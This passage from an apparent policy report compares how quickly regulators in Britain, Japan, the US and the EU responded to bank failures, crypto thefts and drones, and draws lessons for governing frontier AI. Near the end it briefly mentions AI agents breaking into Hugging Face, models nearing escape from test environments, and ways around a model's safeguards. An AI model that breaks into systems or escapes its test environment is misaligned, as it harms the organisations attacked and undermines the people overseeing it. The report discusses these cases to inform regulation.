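Under the same kind of rule, the same regulator was therefore intrusive with firms that sold to the public and deferential towards big banks. Black attributes the difference largely to politics, since consumers vote and retail business was unlikely to move to New York. She suggests that the FSA may not have been principles-based enough in supervising the big banks. The comparison helps separate the effects of the rules from those of the supervision, but it doesn't prove that the stricter supervision worked. The government that took office in 2010 criticised the FSA for paying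 too little attention to retail customers.

Some of the weaknesses do come from goal-based rules themselves. A firm has to guess how the regulator will interpret a broad principle, and may guess wrong. Firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves if the regulator punishes every wrong guess, but the principle has little force if it punishes none. The FSA first assured firms that it would not act against them for breaching a principle alone, then reversed that position. Cases based solely on principles rose from 30 percent of its enforcement actions in 2006/07 to 44 percent the following year.

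Goal-based rules also depend on trust, because the regulator lets managers choose the method and relies on much of what they report. The FSA largely withdrew that trust after the crisis. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts in financial firms and turned down 25. Black thought the loss of trust might end principles-based supervision in practice, even if the principles stayed in the rulebook.

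Detailed rules did not do well either. According to Mondo Visione's *The Financial Services Authority Publishes "The Turner Review"* (2009), the FSA's own inquiry, the Turner Review, blamed the crisis on economic imbalances, financial innovation of little social value, and serious deficiencies in bank capital and liquidity rules. It also found an exaggerated faith in markets' ability to correct themselves. Officials who held that faith would probably have written permissive detailed rules too. Black concluded that every regulatory technique in use during the crisis had failed at least once, so the crisis is poor evidence for preferring one kind of rule to another.

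### The British sandbox

Britain split the FSA in 2013, and one of its successors, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened a regulatory sandbox in 2016. The sandbox is a supervised trial with real customers, unlike the sealed software environments in which developers test AI agents.

A company applies to the sandbox with a product that is new, likely to benefit consumers and ready to test, and must show why it needs the sandbox. If the company lacks a licence, the FCA can authorise it for the test alone. The company and the FCA agree in advance on how many customers may take part, how long the test will last (often about six months) and how the company will protect those customers. The FCA can give guidance on how its rules apply, and can waive some of its own rules but not an act of parliament. After the test, the company reports the results. It can then apply to have the restrictions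 on its licence lifted, change the product or abandon it.

The best-known evaluation, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), began as a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Companies entered the sandbox at different times, so the researchers could compare how much a company raised before and after entry with what others raised over the same period, including companies that had yet to enter.

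Companies raised 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, and their probability of raising any rose by a relative 50 percent, for example from 20 to 30 percent. They were also more likely to survive and obtain patents. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains that the sandbox seems to work by giving investors better information about a company and lowering the cost of dealing with regulation.

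Comparing earlier with later entrants is sensible because the FCA accepted both groups, so its choice of promising companies can't easily explain the result. The comparison does less to rule out the possibility that companies apply to the sandbox when they are ready to grow and would have looked for money at about that time anyway.

Even if the sandbox caused the whole increase in funding, that would not show that the products were safe. Investors want a return, and a product can be profitable while harming its customers. Northern Rock, for example, borrowed easily until the summer of 2007. The survival figures have the same limitation because they measure whether companies survived, not whether customers kept their savings. A test of safety would compare complaints or losses among customers of sandbox companies with those among customers of similar companies outside it. Hellmann, Montag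 and Vulkan (2022) set out to measure growth, funding and benefits to the wider industry, which also mostly concern companies.

The funding study also doesn't show that Britain changed its rules any faster. A waiver helps one company, while its competitors remain under the old rule until the FCA rewrites it. To measure a gain in speed, a researcher would need to know when a test exposed a problem with a rule and when the FCA amended it. The sandbox may well help officials notice problems, because they see a product before it reaches the mass market, but the study wasn't designed to measure that.

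### From Mt. Gox to a registration law

Japan had no law designed for crypto exchanges when Mt. Gox, once the world's largest bitcoin exchange, collapsed in Tokyo in February 2014. Parliament amended the Payment Services Act to cover them in May 2016, and the amendment took effect in April 2017. According to *暗号資産取引に係る規制の見直しについて*, a presentation by an official of Japan's Financial Services Agency (Saito, 2026), the exchanges' main duties were to register, hold a minimum amount of capital, inform their customers, keep customers' money separate from their own, run secure systems and check the identity of anyone opening an account.

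Mt. Gox was only part of the reason for the law. In June 2015 the G7 countries promised to regulate virtual currencies, and an international body that fights money laundering told governments to register or license exchanges. Parliament passed the law less than a year later, so international pressure may have determined the timing.

In January 2018 thieves stole customers' cryptocurrency from Coincheck, another exchange in Tokyo. Coincheck had applied for registration but not yet received it, and was trading under a transitional rule. The law still gave the agency authority over the company, and three days after the theft the agency ordered Coincheck to improve its business. No Japanese regulator had comparable powers over Mt. Gox in 2014.

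The duty to run secure systems was a goal-based rule, and it had not been enough. Saito explains that the exchanges had grown rapidly and their internal controls had not kept up. Parliament responded in 2019 by prescribing a method, which generally required exchanges to keep customers' assets offline from May 2020. It also renamed "virtual currency" as "crypto-assets" and extended securities law to some tokens and derivatives.

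| Starting point | Revised statute | Duties in force |
|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox collapses, February 2014 | May 2016 (27 months) | April 2017 (37 months) |
| Thieves rob Coincheck, January 2018 | May 2019 (16 months) | May 2020 (27 months) |
| Agency publishes paper on crypto as an investment, April 2025 | July 2026 (15 months) | Expected in 2027 (at least 20 months) |

The third row starts from an official document because there was no single shock. People had been buying crypto-assets as investments for years before the agency published its paper, so the true lag is longer than the table shows. The first two rows are easier to compare. Parliament was quicker the second time, when it was amending an existing scheme, but the new duties still didn't apply to companies until more than two years after the theft.

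### How an industry body fills the gap

The exchanges' own association could set rules sooner. In October 2018, nine months after the Coincheck theft, the Financial Services Agency recognised the association, now called the Japan Virtual and Crypto assets Exchange Association, as the industry's self-regulatory body. Its rules therefore had official backing eighteen months before the amended statute took effect.

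Parliament sets broad duties in the statute, such as keeping customers' assets safe, and the agency adds orders and supervisory guidelines. The association writes the detailed rules, such as which new coins an exchange may offer, and can amend them without going back to parliament. If thieves found a new way to steal an exchange's keys, the association could in principle require a countermeasure within weeks.

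Under the statute, the agency can refuse to register an exchange outside the association if it hasn't adopted internal rules equivalent to the association's or can't follow them, and an unregistered exchange can't legally trade. The statute thus gives force to detailed rules that parliament never voted on, which is the main difference from Japan's AI guidelines.

Rules that can be revised quickly aren't necessarily good. PwC's *暗号資産に係る 2026 年金商法等改正法の成立* (2026) reports that descriptions of new coins have often been unclear or have not matched the underlying code, and that self-regulation had not secured proper disclosure. The association also depends on the companies it oversees, which pay its fees and lend it staff. The plans Saito presented in June 2026 would bar seconded employees from assessing individual coins, stop the association's officers and staff from holding or trading crypto-assets,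 and create an independent committee or unit for its reviews. The association would also need more money and staff.

### The move to securities law

By the mid-2020s, Japanese law treated crypto-assets as a means of payment, although most people bought them hoping the price would rise. Customers had opened more than 14 million accounts, and about 70 percent of account holders earned less than 7 million yen a year. According to its April 2026 impact assessment, the Financial Services Agency was receiving more than 350 complaints and enquiries about crypto-assets a month, mostly about fraudulent offers or trading.

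A working group met six times from July 2025 and reported in December, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency. The cabinet submitted a bill on 10 April 2026, and parliament passed it on 15 July. The new law moves crypto-assets from the Payment Services Act to the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, which governs securities. Baker McKenzie expects the change to take effect around 2027 (*Japan moves to enhance transparency in crypto asset markets*).

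The law bans insider trading in crypto-assets and raises the penalties for trading without registration. The maximum prison term rises from three years to ten, and the maximum fine from 3 million yen to 10 million (Jiji Press, *Japan Enacts Bill to Boost Crypto Assets Regulation*, 2026). Companies that issue a coin and sell it to the public must first publish information about it. If that information is false, they are strictly liable, meaning they owe investors damages even if they can prove they were not at fault. The outline of Japan's AI bill does not include strict liability.

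Some provisions suggest that the 2020 rule on offline storage had become outdated. PwC explains that assets kept offline can still be stolen, so exchanges will have to build up a reserve to compensate customers. The law will also cover suppliers of the software that exchanges use to manage customers' assets. These suppliers were not regulated before, according to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). A prescribed method can become outdated in this way while the goal of keeping assets safe stays the same.

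Another part of the statute went out of date even faster. In June 2025 Japan created a legal category for crypto trading intermediaries. The category took effect on 1 June 2026, and six weeks later parliament voted to move those businesses into securities law with the rest.

Much of the new regime still has to be written. Parliament left the size of the reserve, the minimum standards for coins and many disclosure details to the cabinet and the agency, and the association will have to revise its own rules to match. Existing exchanges may continue for six months after the law takes effect without registering under it. Those that apply in that time may continue for up to two years while the agency decides. But existing exchanges must follow the new rules of conduct from the first day, unlike the companies awaiting a high-risk AI regime in Europe.

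### How far the comparison with AI goes

Financial regulators and AI officials both depend on companies that hold most of the information. The FSA misjudged Northern Rock partly because it accepted large firms' accounts of themselves, and companies have left some inquiries from Japan's AI officials unanswered. Decentralised crypto exchanges pose a problem similar to that of AI models anyone can download, because their software carries out trades with little human involvement after its release. The working group behind the 2026 law found no established way to regulate such exchanges, and accepted that some crypto activity will always be beyond regulation.

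The comparison is much weaker for licensing. Japanese officials can look up every registered exchange and order any of them to change its systems, as the agency did within days of the Coincheck theft. Japan keeps no such register of AI developers and requires no licence to release a model. The European Union comes closer, since developers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, but they don't need its permission to start training.

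An association like the crypto exchanges' would also be harder to build for frontier AI. The exchanges compete in one national market and must register to enter it. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, most of them are based outside any given regulator's country, and they could write rules that keep smaller rivals out. But they have technical knowledge that officials lack. Such a body could maintain texts like the scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting for rating ways around a model's safeguards, if a government gave it legal force.

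Financial firms also report regularly in figures that supervisors can compare. Under the 2026 law, exchanges will have to calculate their capital ratios, and issuers that sell a coin to the public will generally have to publish information every year. A supervisor can check whether a bank has enough capital, but has no equivalent ratio for how close a model is to breaking out of its test environment. Anthropic has proposed a risk report every six months, but without an agreed measure, officials would find it hard to tell a bad report from a good one.

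The greatest difference is that the losses from a theft at an exchange can be counted, and the exchange or its reserve can repay the customers. The agency plans to base the size of the reserve on how much an exchange holds and how secure its systems are. Nobody could calculate a reserve in the same way for an AI model that helps someone shut down a hospital or make a biological weapon, and money would not undo the harm.

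Regulators can also tell that something has gone wrong when money goes missing. Japan passed its first crypto law after one exchange collapsed and tightened it after thieves robbed another, and customers bore the cost of the delay. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, no money went missing from anyone's account, so officials depended on the companies to tell them what had happened.

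## Drone rules in Japan, the United States and Europe

On 22 April 2015, staff found a drone on the roof of the prime minister's office in Tokyo, so Japanese officials could see that drones had become a security problem without a company telling them. A protester against nuclear power had landed it there, by his own account about two weeks earlier. Japan had a drone law in force by 10 December, less than eight months after the discovery, but did not allow drones to fly beyond their pilots' sight over inhabited areas until December 2022. The United States still has no rule that makes flights beyond the pilot's sight routine.

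### Japan's restrictions of 2015

Parliament's amendment to the Civil Aeronautics Act became law on 11 September 2015. Japan's transport ministry (2018) said in slides that the law was amended because drones were spreading rapidly in filming, crop-spraying and inspection, and because some had fallen from the sky. The landing on the roof was therefore probably not the only cause, though it may well explain why parliament acted so quickly.

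Under the amendment, operators needed the transport minister's permission to fly near airports, at 150 metres or more above the ground, or over densely populated districts. They also needed approval to fly at night, beyond their sight, or within 30 metres of other people or their property. Anyone who broke these rules could be fined up to 500,000 yen, according to a presentation by the transport ministry (2022).

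These rules prescribe conduct, so they are more like a 30 mph limit than California's basic speed law. But the minister could make exceptions for operators who took safety measures. Parliament could act quickly partly because it only had to ban night flights that lacked approval, leaving officials the harder job of working out which flights were safe, one application at a time.

Japan took much longer to set up a way to identify drones. Parliament passed a registration law in June 2020, and registration became mandatory on 20 June 2022, more than seven years after the landing on the roof. Owners of drones weighing 100 grams or more must register them and mark them with a number, and most drones must also transmit their identity by radio. Owners had registered about 310,000 drones by the end of September 2022. For the first six and a half years of the permit system, officials could punish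 a pilot who broke the rules but had no general register in which to look up a drone's owner.

### Flight levels and the yearly roadmap

Japanese officials sort drone flights into four levels, which METI's *「空の産業革命に向けたロードマップ2018」補足資料* (2018) defines as follows.

| Level | Type of flight |
|---|---|
| 1 | The pilot steers the drone within sight |
| 2 | The drone flies automatically within the pilot's sight |
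| 3 | The drone flies beyond sight over places where people are unlikely to be, such as mountains, rivers and forests, with no assistants along the route |
| 4 | The drone flies beyond sight over inhabited areas, with no assistants along the route |

A parcel delivery in a city would be a Level 4 flight. To allow such flights, Japan's government relied on a non-binding roadmap that showed when each type of flight should become possible and what lawmakers, engineers and companies had to do first. A council of officials and industry, set up in 2015, revised the roadmap every year, according to the council's paper for the 2021 edition, *空の産業革命に向けたロードマップ2021* (2021).

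The May 2017 edition already listed the main things a law would have to create, including pilot qualifications and aircraft certification. In 2018 METI was aiming for Level 4 in the early 2020s. The June 2019 edition narrowed this to fiscal year 2022, which ended in March 2023. In 2021 the council decided that Level 4 should begin on remote islands and in mountain areas before spreading to more populated places.

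The government met the target with little time to spare. Parliament passed the law in June 2021, and it took effect on 5 December 2022. Level 4 flights had been "banned under the previous regime", according to Baker McKenzie's *Recent Amendments to the Civil Aeronautics Act Regarding Drone Flights* (2022). An operator now needs a first-class certificate for the drone, a first-class licence for the pilot and permission for the flight, and must follow the operating rules, according to the transport ministry's *Unmanned Aircraft "LEVEL 4" Flight Web Portal* (MLIT, 2023). After the law passed, the ministry spent much of the next eighteen months writing the details. It issued the safety standards for aircraft and the procedure for the practical flying test only in September and October 2022.

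Few companies then used the new permission. Operators carried out only four Level 4 projects from March 2023 to the autumn of 2024, according to *空の産業革命に向けたロードマップ2024* (2024). In December 2023, the government created an intermediate "Level 3.5" to help delivery companies build a business. The roadmap had given ministries a date to work towards, but it did not ensure that operators would have certified aircraft or paying customers.

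The yearly revisions also stopped once Level 4 was legal. The 2024 edition came out 27 months after the previous one and lists no edition for 2023.

Japanese officials can relax some drone restrictions without a new statute. In March 2026, the government issued a notice that exempts exclusively industrial zones from the permit rule for densely populated districts, according to a summary published by the city of Chiba. It could do this by notice because Parliament had left the details of those districts to the ministry.

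### Fourteen years of American rulemaking

In 2012, Congress first told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to integrate drones into the national airspace, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The FAA chose to do this in phases. It completed Part 107, a rule for drones of up to 55 pounds, in 2016 and amended it in 2021 to allow some flights over people and at night, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*.

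Part 107 requires pilots to keep their drones in sight. A company that wants to fly farther has to apply for a waiver, which is permission to depart from the rule in a particular case. Waivers allowed some advanced flights years before there was a general rule for them, and the FAA could learn from those flights. But inspecting a pipeline may mean flying for dozens of miles, and a company that does such work regularly needs more than case-by-case permission. A waiver also leaves the rule unchanged for everyone else, as Britain's financial sandbox does.

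In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the agency four months to propose a general rule and another 16 months to finish it. The agency missed the first deadline, in September 2024, and published the proposal, called Part 108, on 7 August 2025. DroneXL (2026) reported that President Trump had ordered a final rule by 1 February 2026, a deadline the agency also missed.

Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 also passed without a final rule. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations the next morning. The office had received it on 10 July.

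The delay shows that goal-based rules can be slow to write. The FAA's proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, describes its rules as "performance-based". It would replace what AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) calls a "cumbersome" system of waivers.

The most contested question is which aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to yield to a drone. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) lists exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts.

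DroneXL blames the missed February deadline on this dispute rather than on bureaucratic drift. The FAA did reopen public comments in January 2026, and Ryan confirms that it did so specifically for the right-of-way and broadcasting provisions. But the proposal was already almost eleven months late when it came out, before the public could object to its wording, so the dispute can't explain the whole delay.

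Drone companies and private pilots both want safe skies, so restating that goal would not settle who should pay to avoid collisions. Either drone companies pay for better sensors or private pilots pay for new equipment, and frequent revision doesn't make that choice easier.

### European goals and an optional method

A July 2018 law gave the EU authority over drones of all sizes. The European Commission adopted operating rules in May 2019, and they have applied since 31 December 2020. PwC Consulting's *ReAMoプロジェクト 海外制度/国際標準化動向調査 月次レポート* (2026), a survey for a Japanese government project, describes their three categories. The "open" category covers flights within sight. The "specific" category covers riskier flights, such as those beyond sight or over bystanders. The "certified" category covers air taxis and the most dangerous drone operations.

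Article 11 of the rules governs the specific category. An operator must assess the risk of a planned operation and obtain authorisation from the national aviation authority. These duties are binding. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes accepted methods for meeting them, which 120magl's *EASA ED Decision 2025/018/R* stresses are not binding.

JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the main method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). Its target for people on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours, according to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). In the air, the target is fewer than one collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.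 EASA based these figures on the risk that crewed aircraft already pose to other people.

The target determines how reliable a drone must be. The highest acceptable rate of losing control is the target death rate divided by the chance that a loss of control kills someone. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 over a village, the operator may lose control at most once per 1,000 flight hours (0.000001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.001). Over a town with ten times as many people per square kilometre, the chance is roughly 1 in 100, so the limit is once per 10,000 hours. The village and town figures are invented, and SORA replaces most such calculations with tables.

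### A one-metre drone over farmland

Suppose a company wants to inspect crops with a drone that is one metre across and has a top speed of 25 metres per second. It will fly beyond the pilot's sight over small farms, where fewer than 50 people live per square kilometre. In simplified form, SORA works like this:

1. **Ground risk.** The company looks up the drone's size and speed and the density of people below. The table gives class 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. In most of the table, ten times as many people add one class, so the same drone would be in class 5 over a suburb.
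2. **Credit for safeguards.** The drone is too light to break through the roof of a house, and most people in the area are indoors. The company can therefore subtract one class, which leaves class 2.
3. **Air risk.** The company rates the chance of meeting other aircraft from a (lowest) to d (highest), based on altitude, nearby airports and whether controllers manage the airspace. Assume that this flight, low over the countryside and far from any airport, is in class b.
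4. **Required level of assurance.** A table combines the two classes into one of six levels, from I to VI. Ground class 2 and air class b give level II, according to DroneTalks' *Step 7 of the SORA methodology*.
5. **Evidence.** The level determines how thoroughly the company must show that it meets 17 safety objectives, which cover matters such as training, maintenance, human error and bad weather. It must also show that a drone that goes out of control is unlikely to fly off into neighbouring areas.

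The same drone over the same farm would need very different evidence if the air above were busier.

| Air risk class | Level | Evidence that the drone's design is safe |
|---|---|---|
| a | I | The designer's statement, if the national authority accepts it |
| b | II | The designer's statement, if the national authority accepts it |
| c | IV | A report from EASA verifying the design |
| d | VI | A type certificate from EASA, as in traditional aircraft certification |

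SORA also rates a safeguard both on how good it is and on how well the company has proved it, and bases the credit on the lower of the two ratings. A parachute can lower the ground risk by one or two classes, but even an excellent one generally gets no credit if the company only declares that it works. AI guidelines rarely make this distinction, although a developer's own assurance that a filter works is much weaker evidence than an outside test.

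The method does not cover privacy, security or collisions between two drones, and authorities have to assess damage to critical infrastructure separately. Deliberately landing a drone on a prime minister's roof would therefore be largely outside its scope.

### Six years to the next version

The authorities can revise SORA without changing the law. JARUS released *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA)* (2019), version 2.0, in January 2019, and EASA adopted it that October. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) reports that, after nearly four years of use, operators and national authorities wanted EASA to resolve ambiguities and simplify some procedures. JARUS issued version 2.5, including *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), on 13 May 2024. EASA adopted it on 15 September 2025 without amending any regulations, which the explanatory note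 records as "n/a" under regulations to be amended.

When EASA adapted JARUS's international text, it removed the detailed cybersecurity requirements because it considered them out of proportion to the risk. It still recommended that operators check for weaknesses, particularly in operations above level III. An agency can easily make such changes when the method is only guidance.

But EASA took sixteen months to adopt a text that JARUS had already finished, and it adopted the two versions almost six years apart. In that time, Japan's parliament amended the drone provisions of its aviation law at least twice, in 2020 and 2021. Japan was still building a system that Europe already had, so it had more to legislate. Even so, European officials revised their method slowly, although they didn't need new legislation to do it.

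Operators also needed time to switch. Civil Aviation Authority Norway accepted new applications under the old version until 31 March 2026, six months after EASA published the new one (*Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025). Its permits last two years, so an operator that applied just before the cut-off could still be flying under a permit based on the 2019 method in spring 2028, almost four years after JARUS replaced it. This is probably harmless for drones over farmland, since the old method had its faults but did not suddenly become dangerous. If an AI guideline had the same transition, some companies would still be following the old version several model generations later.

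### Fast restriction and slow permission

The intervals from trigger to binding rule differ greatly.

| Rule | Counted from | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan restricts drone flights | Drone found on the roof, 22 April 2015 | 10 December 2015 | Under 8 months |
| Japan allows Level 4 flights | Target set in the roadmap, 21 June 2019 | 5 December 2022 | 41 months |
| United States allows small drones within sight under a general rule | Mandate from Congress, 2012 | 2016 | About 4 years |
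| United States allows routine flights beyond sight | Mandate from Congress, 2012 | Not by 8 December 2026 | About 14 years so far |
| EU sets operating rules for all drones | EU law of 4 July 2018 | 31 December 2020 | 30 months |

The starting points are not equivalent, and only the first row begins with a shock. The European figure looks good partly because the count starts when the EU took charge, years after drones went on sale. Counting Japan's Level 4 from the roadmap of May 2017 instead of the 2019 target would lengthen that interval to five and a half years. Still, Japan's restriction took well under a year, while its Level 4 permission took several years from either starting date.

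Lawmakers can restrict drone flights knowing only that some are dangerous, but officials have to decide what makes a drone reliable, how to test its pilot and who will inspect it before they permit flights over a town. Officials also face less pressure to grant permission quickly. Voters can see why a government should act after a visible incident, while a delayed permission mostly hurts companies that have yet to start a service.

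One fast restriction in one country doesn't establish a general pattern. After the Coincheck theft, Japan took 27 months to bring new statutory duties into force. The drone law was quick partly because parliament left the difficult decisions to officials. Some of the time saved was lost later, as operators waited for permits and parliament wrote the rules for Level 4.

For frontier AI, whether an activity is allowed before rules exist matters more than how quickly the rules are written. In 2020, a company that wanted to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight over a Japanese city had to wait for the law to change, so the public was not exposed to the risk in the meantime. Most governments let developers release AI models without prior approval, so people are already using a new capability while officials work out what to require. Slow rulemaking on drones mainly delays benefits, some of them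 important, such as medical deliveries to remote islands, but with AI it also prolongs exposure to danger.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A SORA calculation starts from the place where the drone will fly. The authority can find out how many people live under the flight path and how many aircraft pass above it, and can confine an operation to one valley before allowing it over a city. Japan took this approach on a larger scale when it planned to start Level 4 flights on islands and in the mountains. Even a stray drone can fly only until its battery runs out. An AI developer, by contrast, can release a model in dozens of countries at once, and once people have downloaded it, they can copy it and run it anywhere.

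Drones are also easier to register than AI models, because each drone is a physical object that can carry a number and broadcast its identity. A government could register AI developers, but it could not count the copies of a downloadable model.

Drone regulators also have better evidence than AI regulators. A drone's width is easy to measure, but researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's abilities. EASA chose deaths as its measure partly because authorities nearly always learn of them. AI incidents are much easier to miss, especially when a developer doesn't report them, as with OpenAI and RubyGems.

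The parallel is closer for companies that deploy AI agents, because they choose an agent's tools, data and permissions much as an operator chooses a flight path. A regulator could sort those choices into classes and ask for stronger evidence as the possible damage grows. Dayos, the Singapore software company, already does something similar when it decides which requests its agent may handle alone. But while a drone's size and top speed rarely change after the assessment, a supplier can replace an agent's model at any time, and the company would then have to reassess the agent.

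## Where the cases agree and differ on speed and force

Japan had enforceable limits on drones less than eight months after staff found one on the prime minister's roof, but it took fourteen months to publish non-binding advice on AI agents. The table compares these responses with the others. It measures uptake lag from publication and the other three intervals from the event in the first column, which for Claude Mythos is again 8 May 2026.

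| Response and starting event | Noticing | Text lag | Uptake lag | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary commitments, from ChatGPT | Under 8 months | Under 8 months | Unknown | None in the commitments |
| Japan's merged AI guidelines, from ChatGPT | About 6 months | Almost 17 months | Unknown | None in the guidelines |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, from ChatGPT | Unknown | 19 months | Legal deadline after 13 months | 44 months |
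| Singapore's framework for agents, from Operator | 9 months | 12 months | Unknown | None over developers |
| Japan's advice on agents, from Operator | Under 2 months | 14 months | Unknown | None in the guidelines |
| South Korea's bill on agents, from Operator | 17 months | Not passed by August 2026 | Not started | 12 months, in limited cases |
| US export controls, from Mythos | Under 1 month | 35 days | Hours | Already in place |
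| Singapore's cybersecurity code, from Mythos | Already noticed | Under 3 months | Main deadline after 12 months | Already in place, but not over developers |
| Japan's AI bill, from Mythos | Under 2 months | Outline only, after 7 months | Not started | 13 to 35 months (projected) |
| British bank principles, from Northern Rock's rescue | 6 months at most | No new text needed | Unknown | Already in place |
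| Japan's crypto law, from the Coincheck theft | 3 days | 16 months | Legal deadline after 11 months | Already in place |
| Japan's drone limits, from the roof landing | Same day | Under 5 months | Legal deadline after 3 months | Under 8 months |
| US rule for flights beyond sight, from the 2012 mandate | Same day | No final rule after 14 years | Not started | Already in place |

Guidelines were not reliably faster than statutes. The EU, which already had a bill under way, published its binding rules only about two months after Japan published its merged guidelines. The White House was much quicker than either, but it was collecting eight promises rather than writing detailed guidance.

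Speed depended most on whether officials already had the authority to act. The US Commerce Department, Singapore's cyber agency and Japan's Financial Services Agency all issued binding orders or rules within three months of a shock, under existing laws. Where governments needed a new statute, it usually took well over a year. Japan's drone limits are the exception, because parliament saved time by leaving the hard decisions to officials. Authority alone is not enough, however, since the FAA has had it throughout its fourteen years of work on drone flights beyond the operator's sight.

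The uptake column is the weakest. It has no dates for any of the AI guidelines, so nobody can calculate their full regulatory lag. A legal deadline is only slightly better, because it shows when companies had to comply, which may not be when they did. To measure uptake, researchers would have to score the same companies shortly before each new edition and at intervals afterward. Wang and colleagues built a scoring method that could do this, but they applied it only once.

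### The wait built into a fixed cycle

Part of the text lag comes from the publishing schedule. Suppose a ministry publishes a new edition every T months and stops accepting new content D months before each one. If a new ability appears just before the cut-off, the ministry can cover it D months later. If it appears just after, it has to wait for the next edition, T + D months away. If abilities appear at random times, the average wait is halfway between the two, or T/2 + D months.

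The table applies this to several schedules. The last column shows how much AI's time horizon would grow during the average wait if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Interval between editions (T) | Drafting time (D) | Average wait | Longest wait | Growth during the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 months | 11 months | 17 months | 3.1 doublings (8.3-fold) |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months | 2.5 doublings (5.7-fold) |
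| 12 months | 1 month | 7 months | 13 months | 1.9 doublings (3.8-fold) |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months | 1.25 doublings (2.4-fold) |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months | 0.7 doublings (1.6-fold) |

The first row roughly matches Japan's schedule for version 1.2. Advice on agents took fourteen months, which is within the 5 to 17 months that such a schedule allows, so another ministry with the same calendar would probably have done no better.

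If drafting takes three months, moving from yearly to quarterly editions halves the average wait, from 9 months to 4.5. Monthly editions would only reduce it further to 3.5 months, and no schedule could bring it below the three months of drafting, during which the time horizon would grow 1.8-fold. Cutting a month from drafting shortens the average wait by a full month, twice as much as cutting a month from the interval between editions.

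Quarterly editions also leave little time for feedback and adoption. If drafting takes three months, the ministry has to settle the content of the next edition by the day it publishes the current one, so companies' comments on the current edition could influence only the edition after next. Norway gave drone operators six months to switch to a new version of their risk method. An AI company that took as long would finish adopting one edition just as the ministry published the second edition after it.

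The calculation assumes that officials notice an ability at once, an assumption that favours the ministry. It also treats every ability as equally urgent. At the older doubling time of about seven months, only 1.3 doublings would occur during the average nine-month wait, and a yearly guideline would look much more reasonable.

### Whether a good goal needs revising

A defender of goal-based rules could object that the arithmetic applies only to detailed guidance, because a broad goal covers a new hacking ability as soon as it appears.

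*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most careful version of this argument. It points out that policymakers can write a principle before anybody knows which precautions work, and need to update it less often than a specific rule. In its example, developers had mostly tried to prevent misuse by using human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally may work better. A rule prescribing training on human feedback would have tied companies to what may be the weaker method, while a requirement that models resist attempts to get around their safeguards would have allowed either.

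The wording of several rules has held up, as this argument predicts. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applied to agents without amendment, and Britain's eleven banking principles needed no redrafting after 2008. But companies and officials still had to agree on what the words required, so the delay shifted from updating the text to interpreting it. Anthropic and the Commerce Department, for example, both wanted Claude Fable 5 to be safe but disagreed about how serious its weakness was. They settled the question in negotiations after Anthropic had withdrawn the product.

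*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites Louis Kaplow's general economic account of this trade-off, in which specific rules cost more to write, while broad standards cost more to predict and enforce. This suggests treating different companies differently. A regulator can discuss a broad goal individually with the handful of companies that build frontier models, but not with the thousands of shops and banks that deploy agents. For them, it makes more sense to work out once what the goal requires and publish the answer.

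Officials also need enough technical knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can learn to judge what companies propose. They suggest requiring safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) and stationing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. The European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, so it could hardly station staff at many companies.

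Finally, the companies have to want to reach the goal, or someone has to make them. A company that takes expensive precautions alone may fall behind. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that each developer can slow its own work but not its rivals', so a developer that paused alone could lose years without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure. The paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

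Schuett and colleagues expect this conflict of interest, which is why they want legally binding principles, close oversight and a rapid increase in regulators' expertise. Their argument therefore supports Article 55 much more than it supports voluntary guidelines in Japan or Singapore. They also expect rules to become more specific as good practice emerges, but until then they warn against too much detail, even in voluntary standards. A member of METI's panel, by contrast, wanted the guidelines to name measures such as sandboxing. They may both be right about different companies, since the guidelines' readers include many firms with no safety researchers of their own.

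### Mistakes in early statutes

Opponents of new AI statutes fear that legislators will write their early misunderstandings into law. Dickinson's main example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wanted to punish hackers who broke into sensitive government and financial systems, so it banned people from exceeding their "authorized access" to certain computers. In 1996 it extended the law to almost any machine connected to the internet. As office computers became common, employers and prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked social media at work against company policy had broken federal law. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021.

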